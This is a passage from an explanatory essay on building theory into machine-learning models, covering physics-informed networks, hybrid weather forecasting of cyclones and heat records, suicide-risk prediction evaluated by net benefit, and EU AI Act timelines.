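For text, a language model can rate how strongly a post expresses a construct such as burdensomeness. This should avoid the worst mistakes of word lists, since a good model takes context into account. Researchers still need to compare its ratings with people's, and simple agreement is a poor measure when a construct is rare. Suppose that 5% of posts express burdensomeness. A model that always answers no agrees with human raters on 95% of posts. So does a model that flags 5% of posts and is right about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

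kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is also 95% for the model that always answers no, so its kappa is 0. For the other model, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.47.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the model rates posts as people do, so the ratings also need checking against questionnaires or interviews. Accurate ratings may still be too crude to preserve what matters in a theory, which may be why BEAST's tendencies predicted poorly in the experiment with gambles described in words.

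### Naming what a network has found

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, letting a network find a useful pattern and then naming it. Ophir and colleagues did a simple version of this by looking for words typical of users their network had classified correctly. Users at risk swore more and wrote more about pain, sickness and hospitals. Users who were not at risk used more religious words, such as "church" and "faith". Someone compiling a list of warning signs could easily have missed the religious words, because they are a sign of safety.

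Software can also do the naming. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each CLIP embedding as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned collection. The method then names each pattern with one of the 20,000 most common English words. The pattern named "asleep", for instance, responded to sleeping animals of many species.

It is hard to tell whether such a pattern has a single meaning, and Alshami and colleagues got conflicting results from two measures. When a language model described the image regions that activated each pattern most strongly, the descriptions varied so much that most patterns seemed to mix several meanings. When the researchers compared the regions' visual embeddings instead, most patterns seemed to have one meaning. They trust the second measure more because it agrees with earlier studies in which people judged the patterns.

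Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, give the best-known example from social science. They trained a network to predict whether an American judge would jail a defendant until trial, using only the defendant's mug shot. The face accounted for up to half of the variation their algorithms could predict in judges' decisions. Race, age and other demographic facts did not explain this, and neither did impressions that psychologists already study, such as how trustworthy a face looks.

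To find out what the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a second network generate artificial faces and gradually alter them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked what differed, and many answered that one face looked better groomed. Other people then rated the real mug shots for grooming, and defendants who looked well groomed were jailed less often. After removing the effect of grooming, the researchers repeated the procedure and found a second feature, a fuller or heavier face, which also went with a lower chance of jail.

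This method tests its interpretation of the network by having new people rate the real photos. A name that merely sounded right would have failed to predict the judges' decisions. The ratings also guard against leakage, because the raters never saw the network's scores and could not pass on anything hidden in them. But the ratings can't show that judges react to grooming itself. A defendant who looks unkempt may have been drunk or homeless when arrested, and a judge might be responding to that. To separate these explanations, researchers would need an experiment that changes only the face.

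## What happens when theory is built into the structure or training of a network?

Researchers can use a theory that only names concepts to choose which inputs to measure or score. If the theory is an equation, they can also build it into the network itself. Most of the evidence on doing this comes from physics, especially weather forecasting, because physics has the most reliable equations.

### Three ways to build in a law

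A physics-informed neural network has a penalty for breaking a known law:

loss = data error + λ × average squared violation of the law

Training minimizes this loss. Suppose a network predicts the speed of a falling object at each moment, and the law is that speed grows by 9.8 metres per second every second. The violation is the difference between 9.8 and the rate at which the predicted speed changes. Software can calculate this difference at any moment, even one with no measurement. The network is an ordinary one if λ is 0, but as λ becomes very large, it follows the law even where the data contradict it. Choosing λ is therefore much like choosing the amount of shrinkage in the earlier hybrid, and just as hard with little data.

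A hard constraint makes violations impossible. For example, this network's predicted risk can only rise with dose:

risk = S(b + a₁² × S(w₁² × dose + c₁) + a₂² × S(w₂² × dose + c₂) + …)

S is a curve that always rises. Squares can't be negative, so each piece rises or stays flat as the dose goes up, whatever weights training finds. This prevents chance dips in the predicted risk at high doses when few patients received them. But if a small dose protects people and a large one harms them, the network can't represent that pattern.

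The remaining design puts a learned term inside an equation:

rate of change = known physics + network(current state)

Software starts from a known state, adds up the changes in small steps, and compares the resulting path with the observed one. Training adjusts only the network, which has to learn just what the equation leaves out.

### A falling object

Suppose an object's speed v follows dv/dt = 9.8 − 0.01v², where the last term is air resistance. A researcher doesn't know that term but has precise measurements of the first three seconds, when the speed climbs from 0 to 23.0 metres per second. The table compares three models at two seconds, inside the training range, and at ten seconds, far outside it.

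| Model | Speed at 2 seconds | Speed at 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 17.4 | 31.2 |
| Network that predicts speed from time | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Gravity alone | 19.6 | 98.0 |
| Gravity plus a learned drag term | 17.4 | 32.4 |

Both networks extrapolate in a straight line beyond their data, as a common type of network does. At three seconds the object is still gaining 4.5 metres per second every second, so the pure network's predicted speed keeps rising at that rate. The hybrid instead extrapolates drag against speed in a straight line. Its predicted drag grows until it cancels gravity, so the predicted speed levels off at about the right value.

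The hybrid's success depends on how its learned drag term extrapolates, because its training data had no speeds above 23.0 either. If the drag network levelled off above that speed, the hybrid would also predict 54.6. A hard constraint that drag never falls as speed rises helps a little, by limiting the prediction to between 23.0 and 54.6.

A penalty would work very well if the researcher knew that drag grows with the square of speed. Training could enforce that law up to ten seconds and would only have to find the number 0.01. But the researcher wouldn't need a network then, because a standard method could fit that number directly.

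### Why penalties often disappoint

Published comparisons often leave out strong standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, reviewed papers claiming that machine learning solved these equations better than standard methods. Of 76 papers, 60 used a weak baseline. For example, a network can look much faster if the standard method is set to a far higher accuracy than the network's. The review covered more than physics-informed networks, but researchers who test those networks face the same temptation to use weak baselines.

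Penalising a network for violating a law can also make training very slow. One example is a law with a second derivative, such as the one for heat in a rod. The network's error can be treated as a sum of waves. Differentiating sin(nx) twice multiplies its size by n², so a wave with n humps and height a adds a squared violation proportional to n⁴a². A ten-hump wave therefore adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty as a one-hump wave of the same height. Simple gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the most heavily penalised wave. If that wave has ten humps, the one-hump wave shrinks by only about one part in 10,000 per step. The network's output can nearly satisfy the law everywhere and still have the wrong overall shape.

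Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such failures in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. In one of their tests, the law was simply that a pattern moves at a constant speed. The networks learned slow patterns but failed on fast ones, although the networks were large enough to represent the answer. When the researchers started training with a slow pattern and gradually sped it up, errors became up to 10 to 100 times smaller. So the difficulty was in the training, and better training methods can reduce it.

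*Bridging data and theory* (Pickles, Xiouras and colleagues, 2026) reviews hybrid models of crystallisation, the step in drug manufacturing in which a dissolved drug forms solid crystals. One team trained a physics-informed network for aspirin and got good results, but only in simulation. The team simulated the factory with the same equations that the network was penalised for violating, so the equations could not be wrong in this test.

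Learned terms have a better record there. One team kept the equation that tracks the crystal population and replaced only its formulas for how fast crystals form and grow. With seven experimental batches, the hybrid was about as accurate as the conventional model and better at predicting how new crystals form. Another team used 20 to 26 experiments and reduced the deviation between predicted and measured crystal sizes from 5.29% to 1.1%. Nobody knows how well that model works outside its training conditions. Pickles and colleagues found no hybrid that had controlled industrial-scale equipment in a full experimental test.

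### A tumour with two scans

In medicine, an equation can make up for very few measurements of each patient. According to Metzcar and colleagues, two or three MRI scans can be enough to fit a growth equation to one patient's tumour, whereas a deep network that predicts the response to radiotherapy might need images from hundreds of patients.

The choice of equation matters a great deal. Suppose a tumour measures 10 cubic centimetres on a first scan and 14 on a second scan 30 days later. Exponential growth and growth that slows towards a limit of 30 cubic centimetres can both fit these scans exactly. If growth is exponential, the tumour will measure 27.4 cubic centimetres 90 days after the first scan. If it slows towards the limit, the tumour will measure 21.8. A network trained on other patients could learn how real tumours depart from either curve, and a hybrid model could add that correction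 to the equation's growth rate.

A simpler combination has already improved predictions for metastatic neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Metzcar and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fitted equations for growth and spread to each patient, then used the fitted numbers as features in a survival regression. The regression predicted much better than with clinical data alone. One weakness of this two-step approach is that the regression treats the fitted numbers as exact, so any errors in them carry over into it.

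### Forecasting the weather with equations, data or both

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how it changes, a few minutes at a time. Clouds are often smaller than a box, so the model approximates their effects with formulas tuned to past data. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, to estimate probabilities. The usual benchmarks are the 50-member ensemble and the single high-resolution forecast, HRES, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

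GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, contains no equations of motion. It learned from about 40 years of weather data to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it repeats that step to forecast further. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the network identified unusually hot conditions (the top 2% for the place and season) better than HRES five and ten days ahead, but HRES did better at 12 hours.

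*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a hybrid that keeps the equations for large-scale air movement and adds a learned term, a network that supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and rain within each vertical column of air. In earlier hybrids, researchers had trained the network separately and then inserted it into the physics model, and the combined model often became unstable. To train NeuralGCM, the researchers ran the whole model to make forecasts of up to five days, compared them with the real weather, and traced the error back through hundreds of steps to adjust the network.

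The version of NeuralGCM with a grid of about 0.7 degrees (roughly 80 km) matched GraphCast over the first one to three days, and both beat the physics models. An ensemble version with a grid of about 140 km had lower errors than ECMWF's ensemble for almost all variables up to 15 days ahead. GraphCast's errors tended to grow in years further from its training data, but NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend from 2018 to 2022.

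Kochkov and colleagues estimate that NeuralGCM needs 1,000 to 100,000 times less computation than physics models of similar skill. Most of that reduction probably comes from its grid, which is 8 to 40 times coarser. A grid n times coarser has n² times fewer columns and allows time steps n times longer, so it needs about n³ times less work, which is 512 to 64,000 times for these grids. The network contributes by keeping the forecasts accurate on such a coarse grid.

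NeuralGCM was less reliable far from its training conditions. Fifteen of 37 simulations meant to run for 40 years became unstable. With the sea surface 1 or 2°C warmer, the model reproduced some expected effects of warming, but at 4°C its response differed from what climate scientists expect. The equations of motion still hold in a warmer world, but the learned term has to extrapolate, as the drag network did at speeds outside its training data.

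### The physics inside the training data

The success of purely learned weather models is less free of theory than it looks. Nobody has measured the whole atmosphere every six hours since 1979. GraphCast and its rivals learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with short forecasts from a physics model. In the simplest case, with one quantity and one instrument:

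reconstructed value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K = forecast error variance ÷ (forecast error variance + observation error variance)

If the physics model forecasts 20°C, a thermometer reads 22°C and both are equally uncertain, the reconstruction records 21°C. Where there are few instruments, the value comes mostly from the physics model. This is the same calculation as shrinking an estimate towards a theory. Most learned models also start each forecast from such a reconstruction of current conditions, although a few newer ones work directly from observations.

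A network is therefore trained on millions of examples of physically consistent weather, but it doesn't necessarily learn all the physics. In a tropical cyclone, pressure and wind should balance in a particular way. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found this balance in ERA5's storms, but in forecasts by FourCastNet, an early learned model, it was missing within about 200 km of the storm's centre.

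These models show that forecasters don't need to solve the equations of motion for every new forecast, but not that the training data could have been built without those equations.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Sun and colleagues also tested how a learned model handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the data. One version left out every moment with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, which removed almost all Category 3 to 5 storms. Another was the same size but kept those storms. They then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms, defined by a pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

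The copies trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well. The others barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa, and they predicted that storms already strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. Their forecasts of ordinary weather and of storm tracks were about as good as before, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

Copies whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did much better there, seemingly because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. Strong storms outside the tropics had not helped, although their pressures were just as low, because a different mechanism drives them. Learning from similar events elsewhere may also explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, a success that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking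 extremes* and that *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines.

A penalty that enforces the balance between wind and pressure might not fix the failure on unseen storms, because Sun and colleagues found that balance equally poor in copies of the network that forecast Category 5 storms well and in copies that didn't. They think it is more promising to simulate extreme storms with physics models and add them to the training data. When they wrote, no one had tested whether hybrids such as NeuralGCM extrapolate better to such storms.

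Learned models may extrapolate more easily when they generate possible storms than when they forecast a particular one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) trained a generator without the most extreme rainstorms, and the generator still produced many storms in the excluded range.

### Record heat

Zhang and colleagues tested learned models on local weather records. For each place and month, they took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and looked for later cases that broke them. In 2020 they found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, many of them neighbouring points in the same event. GraphCast and the similar network Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times over all weather, but on the records HRES beat them and a third network, Pangu-Weather, at almost every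 lead time. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison was unfair. Developers train such networks to minimise squared error, so the ideal forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and there is a 20% chance of 41°C and an 80% chance of 35°C. The average is 36.2°C, so even a perfect network of this type would never forecast a record, while a single physics run would forecast one a fifth of the time.

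That explains why the networks forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES was closer on the days when records fell. In the example, a random draw from the two possibilities would have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.4 degrees on the record day, while the average would miss by 4.8. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80% of records, whereas a random draw from a symmetric spread would be above the average about half the time. HRES may contain extra information, perhaps because of its finer grid, or it may run warmer. Zhang and colleagues also found the largest gap at short lead times, when there is the least uncertainty to average over.

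Wessel and colleagues' direct comparison is more convincing. They tested ECMWF's ensemble against two learned models that also produce ensembles, on heat over land in 2022. The table gives the reduction in squared error when forecasting the probability of a record three days ahead, and the share of records hotter than every ensemble member.

| Forecast | Reduction in error | Records hotter than every member |
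|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected ensemble is also a hybrid, because it adjusts the average and spread of the physics forecasts with six numbers fitted to past errors for each place and lead time. This correction let it match the learned models on missed records, but it then forecast too many records and was less accurate overall.

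The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The main test used the reconstructions from which ECMWF starts its forecasts, which the learned models had also trained on. These contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models lost most of their lead when checked against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble gave better probabilities for records at three days. The learned models were ahead again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7% and 10% at three days.

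The study covers only one year, one variable and an older version of ECMWF's ensemble, but it is still good evidence that learned models can forecast local heat records at least as well as physics-based models do. It doesn't overturn the result for cyclones, because a record temperature for London can be normal on a summer day in Madrid, and the training data contain many such days. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic models.

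### Hurricanes in 2026

Cyclones remain the harder test, and the results differ for a storm's location and strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2, a learned model, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble had an average error below 10%. It did reproduce how wind and pressure vary together, so it seems to have learned more of a storm's physics than its weak winds suggest.

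Part of the problem is that networks learn from reconstructions on a coarse grid, which smooth out a cyclone's strongest winds, so the networks predict winds that are too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model trained on both these reconstructions and an expert-curated record of nearly 5,000 real cyclones. In 2023 and 2024, its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised American physics model with a much finer grid. Better training data solved much of a problem that many had blamed on a lack of physics or resolution.

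Alet and colleagues have published the model's forecasts live since June 2025. During that year's Atlantic hurricane season, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using them when preparing official forecasts.

Physics models are still useful. Forecasters usually average several models, which helps most when the models make different mistakes. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of their average is 13% smaller than that of either forecast. When Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to the averages used by the National Hurricane Center, errors fell by 28% for storm tracks and 6% for wind speed. At long lead times, the average of the older models predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, and the combination was better than the older models at lead times of up to five days.

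## What should decide the choice of method when errors do serious harm?

Weather forecasters can judge a model mostly by the size of its errors, because many people use the same forecast for many purposes. A hospital usually predicts suicide attempts to inform one decision, such as whom to phone after discharge or whom to admit. The best method for that hospital is the one that leads to the best decisions, which isn't always the one with the highest AUC.

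### From accuracy to decisions

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and 0.5% of them, or 50 people, will attempt suicide. A model with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 25 of the 50. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950 patients, or about 498. Of the roughly 523 people flagged, only 4.8% will attempt suicide.

Whether 4.8% is good enough depends on what the hospital does next. A phone call costs little and rarely hurts anyone. Compulsory admission can make people lose their jobs or their trust in doctors, so only a much higher risk would justify it.

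Let t be the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. By the same reasoning, a hospital that acts at 5% treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless intervention, and one that acts at 2% treats it as 49 times as bad. These odds put true cases and false alarms on one scale:

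net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t)

Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. At t = 2%, the model's net benefit per 10,000 patients is 25 − 497.5 × 2/98 = 14.8, equivalent to finding about 15 true cases with no false alarms. At t = 5%, it is 25 − 497.5 × 5/95 = −1.2, slightly worse than doing nothing. A model beats doing nothing only if its positive predictive value is above t, and this model's is 4.8%.

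A gain of 0.02 in AUC would let the model detect three more of the 50 cases. This assumes that the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, which puts the model's current AUC at 0.88. Raising it to 0.90 would increase sensitivity from 50% to 56% at the same specificity.

| Policy | People flagged | True cases among them | Net benefit per 10,000 at t = 2% | Net benefit per 10,000 at t = 5% |
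|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on everybody | 10,000 | 50 | −153 | −474 |
| Original model | 523 | 25 | 14.8 | −1.2 |
| Model with an AUC 0.02 higher | 525 | 28 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| Original model, flagging only people with a risk of 5% or more | 135 | 14 | 11.1 | 7.2 |

At t = 5%, the better model is barely worth using. The hospital would gain nearly three times as much by keeping the original model and flagging fewer people, if the model's risk estimates are accurate. A gain of 0.02 in AUC is also hard to confirm, because with 50 cases among 10,000 patients the standard error of the AUC is about 0.03.

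The formula doesn't determine t, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of values of t to show whether one model is better for everyone or only for people with a particular view of the harms.

### Who is at risk, and who would benefit from help

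Net benefit gives every true case the same value, as if help worked equally well for everyone. Suppose help would lower one patient's risk from 20% to 19% and another's from 5% to 2%. A risk model puts the first patient at the top of the list. But helping 100 people like the first would prevent one attempt, and helping 100 people like the second would prevent three. The hospital needs to know:

benefit = risk without help − risk with help

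Nobody can observe the same person's risk both with and without treatment, and hospital records show only what happened under the care that doctors chose. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that models predicting outcomes therefore depend on the treatment policy staying the same. If a hospital uses such a model to change its policy, it can harm patients even though the model was accurate in validation studies. The pneumonia rule about asthma would have caused this kind of harm.

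*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes "causal blind spots" in three common ways of handling past treatment. In an invented example that shows all three, half of a hospital's patients have a severe illness and half a mild one, but the records don't show which. The doctors can tell, and they treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment |
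|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 10% | 6% |
| Mild illness | 2% | 1% |

The average risk would be 6% if nobody received treatment and 3.5% if everybody did, so treatment removes 2.5 points. A model fitted to the records would give a different answer:

- If treatment is one of the inputs, it seems to do harm. Treated patients have an average risk of 5.0% and untreated patients 3.6%, because most treated patients were severely ill.
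- If researchers use only untreated patients, the model estimates the risk without treatment as 3.6% instead of 6%, because most untreated patients had a mild illness.
- If researchers ignore treatment, the model estimates 4.3%. This mixes the risks of treated and untreated people, and it will be wrong as soon as doctors change whom they treat.

Testing these models on new patients at the same hospital would not reveal the problem. If the records included severity, researchers could compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity and get the right answer. They must understand how doctors choose treatments and how the illness develops to know that they need to account for severity.

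Adding every available variable isn't a safe alternative. If treatment works by relieving symptoms, for example, a model that includes symptoms measured after treatment will hide most of the benefit. Theory can help researchers choose the right variables, but AUC doesn't measure how much it helps. The theory may also be wrong about the causes, and the surest check is a randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance.

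### Guidelines against using suicide risk scores

In 2022, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised against using risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It also advised against sorting people into low, medium and high risk. In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this advice, which had covered people who have self-harmed, to everyone in mental health care.

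NHS England concludes that risk prediction doesn't work, relying heavily on what it calls the "low-risk paradox". Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

The paradox is a good reason not to deny care to people rated as low risk, but it doesn't show that the ratings are uninformative. In the worked example, half of the attempts are by people the model didn't flag, but their risk is only 0.26%, about an eighteenth of the risk of the people flagged. Most cases can come from the low-risk group because it is much larger. To judge the British ratings, we would also need to know what share of all patients staff rated as low risk. If it was 95%, suicide was almost five times as common among the remaining 5%.

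A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) makes a similar mistake. It tells educators that suicide risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5% and are therefore wrong over 95% of the time. The model in the worked example also has a positive predictive value below 5%, yet it misclassifies only about 5% of patients. Most of its flags are wrong, but a wrong flag may do little harm if it leads only to a conversation.

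NHS England's stronger argument is that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a rating made on Monday may be a poor guide to risk on Thursday night. It recommends that practitioners work out with each person what makes them more or less safe, and write a safety plan together. Its example is a man called Jamil, who is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has migraines or feels like a burden. The practitioner can work with Jamil on feeling like a burden, whether or not including it would improve a prediction.

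Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's advice goes well beyond its evidence. The review behind it included only two studies, which compared how well different professionals judged the risk of repeated self-harm. Neither tested whether using a tool helps or harms patients. NICE's committee relied mainly on its own experience, and feared that hospitals would use scores to deny care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that the concern is serious, but point out that clinicians also deny care without tools, and that nobody has measured whether this happens more with tools or without them. Fazel helped develop some of these tools, but the two still don't want hospitals to adopt models before testing their effects. They disagree with NICE mostly about how firmly to advise against the tools.

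### What happens when a health system acts on the scores

The US Veterans Health Administration has used a suicide risk model nationally since 2017, in a programme called REACH VET. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that the model runs every month and flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, about 6,800 people a month in 2021. Staff then contact these patients and coordinate their care.

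*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) compared these patients with those just below the cutoff, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. Over 24 months, the top group's suicide rate was 1.58 times that of the group below before the programme began, and 1.46 times afterwards. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.92, or an 8% reduction. But the confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 1.24, so the result is consistent with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. An earlier evaluation did find fewer non-fatal attempts.

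The model therefore ranked people correctly even among the few at highest risk, but nobody has shown that acting on its ranking prevents deaths. Such an effect would be hard to detect because only about one in 470 of the observations in the two groups ended in suicide within six months. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require 1.4 million patients. The low risk also limits what a health service can reasonably do when the model flags someone. A risk of 0.2% may justify a phone call but would not justify compulsory admission.

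### An interview combined with health records

*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) is a useful test of a hybrid for this kind of decision. It analysed 120,398 visits by 83,394 adults to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Nurses typically screened patients face to face with a six-question version of the Columbia scale. Separately, a random forest had calculated each patient's risk from diagnoses, medication, earlier visits and demographics, but staff did not see the result.

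Experts designed the interview, but they didn't base it on a theory of causes like the interpersonal theory. The researchers fitted a regression to the interview answers, then combined its prediction with the forest's in several ways, including a simple average. For suicide attempts within 30 days, the AUC was 0.82 for the interview, 0.73 for the records and 0.88 to 0.89 for the combinations.

The next table shows the share of those attempts that each method caught at four cutoffs. The figure in brackets is the share of visits the method actually flagged, calculated from the published specificity.

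| Intended cutoff | Interview | Records | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 85% (62%) | 87% (51%) | 90–94% (50–52%) |
| Top 10% | 77% (24%) | 29% (11%) | 78–80% (10%) |
| Top 5% | 73% (5%) | 17% (5%) | 70–76% (5%) |
| Top 1% | 24% (1%) | 12% (1%) | 21–24% (1%) |

At the top 5% and top 1%, combining the records with the interview gained almost nothing over the interview alone, despite the large gain in AUC. The records helped at lower cutoffs because they can separate patients with the same interview score, and most patients score the same because they answer no to every question.

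This also makes one of the study's comparisons misleading. At the "top 10%" cutoff, the positive predictive value was 1.3% to 1.4% for the combinations and 0.5% for the interview, and Wilimitis and colleagues report that only the combinations were accurate enough to be worth their cost. But because of the tied scores, the interview flagged 24% of visits at that cutoff. At the next cutoff, it flagged 5% of visits, caught 73% of attempts and had a positive predictive value of 2.5%, almost twice that of the combinations at the top 10%.

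Vanderbilt's existing rule, which is simpler still, also did well. It has no fitted weights and gave a "red" rating to anyone who reported suicidal intent or recent suicidal behaviour. It flagged about 2% of visits and caught 54% of the attempts. At t = 2%, its net benefit is about 4.5 per 10,000 visits, compared with at most 2.9 for the combinations at the top 5% and about 2 at the top 1%. The combinations might match or beat the rule at a cutoff between those two, but the study doesn't report results for one.

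The two sources complemented each other in some ways. The interview predicted attempts better over the next week than over the next six months, while the records did slightly better over the longer period. Of the 514 attempts within 180 days, the records identified 73 that the interview missed at the top-10% cutoff. Men made 84% of those 73 visits, and a quarter were by people with no earlier diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Some of these patients may have hidden suicidal thoughts from the nurse.

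The design limits how much one can conclude from these results:

- All the data came from one medical centre, and the study missed attempts that patients had treated elsewhere. It didn't count deaths by suicide.
- There were only 205 attempts within 30 days, and people with several visits counted several times.
- The researchers fitted the interview's weights to these patients but used the forest as it was, which favoured the interview.
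- Staff acted on worrying answers. If they prevented some attempts, the interview looks less accurate than it was, which is the problem of ignoring treatment again.

The Vanderbilt team later tested whether doctors would act on the records model's predictions. Their randomised trial, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), took place in neurology clinics, which don't screen everyone for suicide risk. When the model predicted a risk of at least 2%, doctors saw either a pop-up alert or a note in the patient's file. They decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the note.

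The trial recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in the following 30 days in either group, so it can't show whether the assessments helped. The absence of attempts does suggest that the predictions were much too high for these clinics. The average predicted risk for the 561 patients was about 3.3%, which implies about 19 attempts. Since there were none, the true rate of recorded attempts is unlikely to be above about 0.5%. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, and a few of the assessments may have prevented one, but this probably doesn't account for all 19. A doctor who chose to act at a predicted risk of 2% would have been acting at a much lower true risk without knowing it.

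### What law and reporting standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, covering problems such as bias, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Date of application |
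|---|---|
| High-risk requirements for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Medical devices come under Annex I, and *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a note from the law firm Reed Smith, confirms that they must comply by August 2028. Other systems on the market before the new rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an old model for years.

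The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to Agent Liability EU's online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation, even when a human makes the decision based on the system's output. The right covers most uses in Annex III but not Annex I, so it would not apply to a suicide-risk model regulated only as a medical device.

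The guide gives 2 August 2026 as that article's starting date. The later amendment didn't postpone the article, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can demand before December 2027.

None of this requires a theory-driven model, although named inputs make an explanation easier to write.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets a reporting standard for clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. It updates a 22-item checklist from 2015. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* explains that such standards are needed because studies often left out key details, such as the population the model was for or even what the model contained. Full reporting lets other people check a model, but it doesn't make the model good. *The risks of risk assessment* calls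 for guidelines that also have researchers state in advance which treatment decision a model should support and estimate the risk relevant to that decision.

### A test protocol for a hybrid

Suppose a team proposes a hybrid that takes a model based on health records and adds a language model's ratings of hopelessness and burdensomeness in doctors' notes. Before testing it, the team should agree with clinicians and patients on what will happen when the hybrid flags a patient, and on a plausible range for t. The steps below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so that a hybrid that fails an early step doesn't need a trial.

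1. **Compare it with a strong, simple baseline.** One baseline should be a fixed rule like Vanderbilt's red rating. Another should be a penalised regression on the same records and questionnaire answers, tuned with as much care as the hybrid. The comparison should use net benefit over the agreed range of t as well as AUC.
2. **Remove the theory.** Retrain and retune the model without the two ratings, then again with ratings of two concepts unrelated to suicide as a placebo.
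3. **Measure uncertainty over people.** Run the kind of paired test that the study of Facebook photos lacked, comparing net benefit as well as AUC. Keep all of a patient's visits together when resampling, refit every version each time, and test only on patients left out of that sample.
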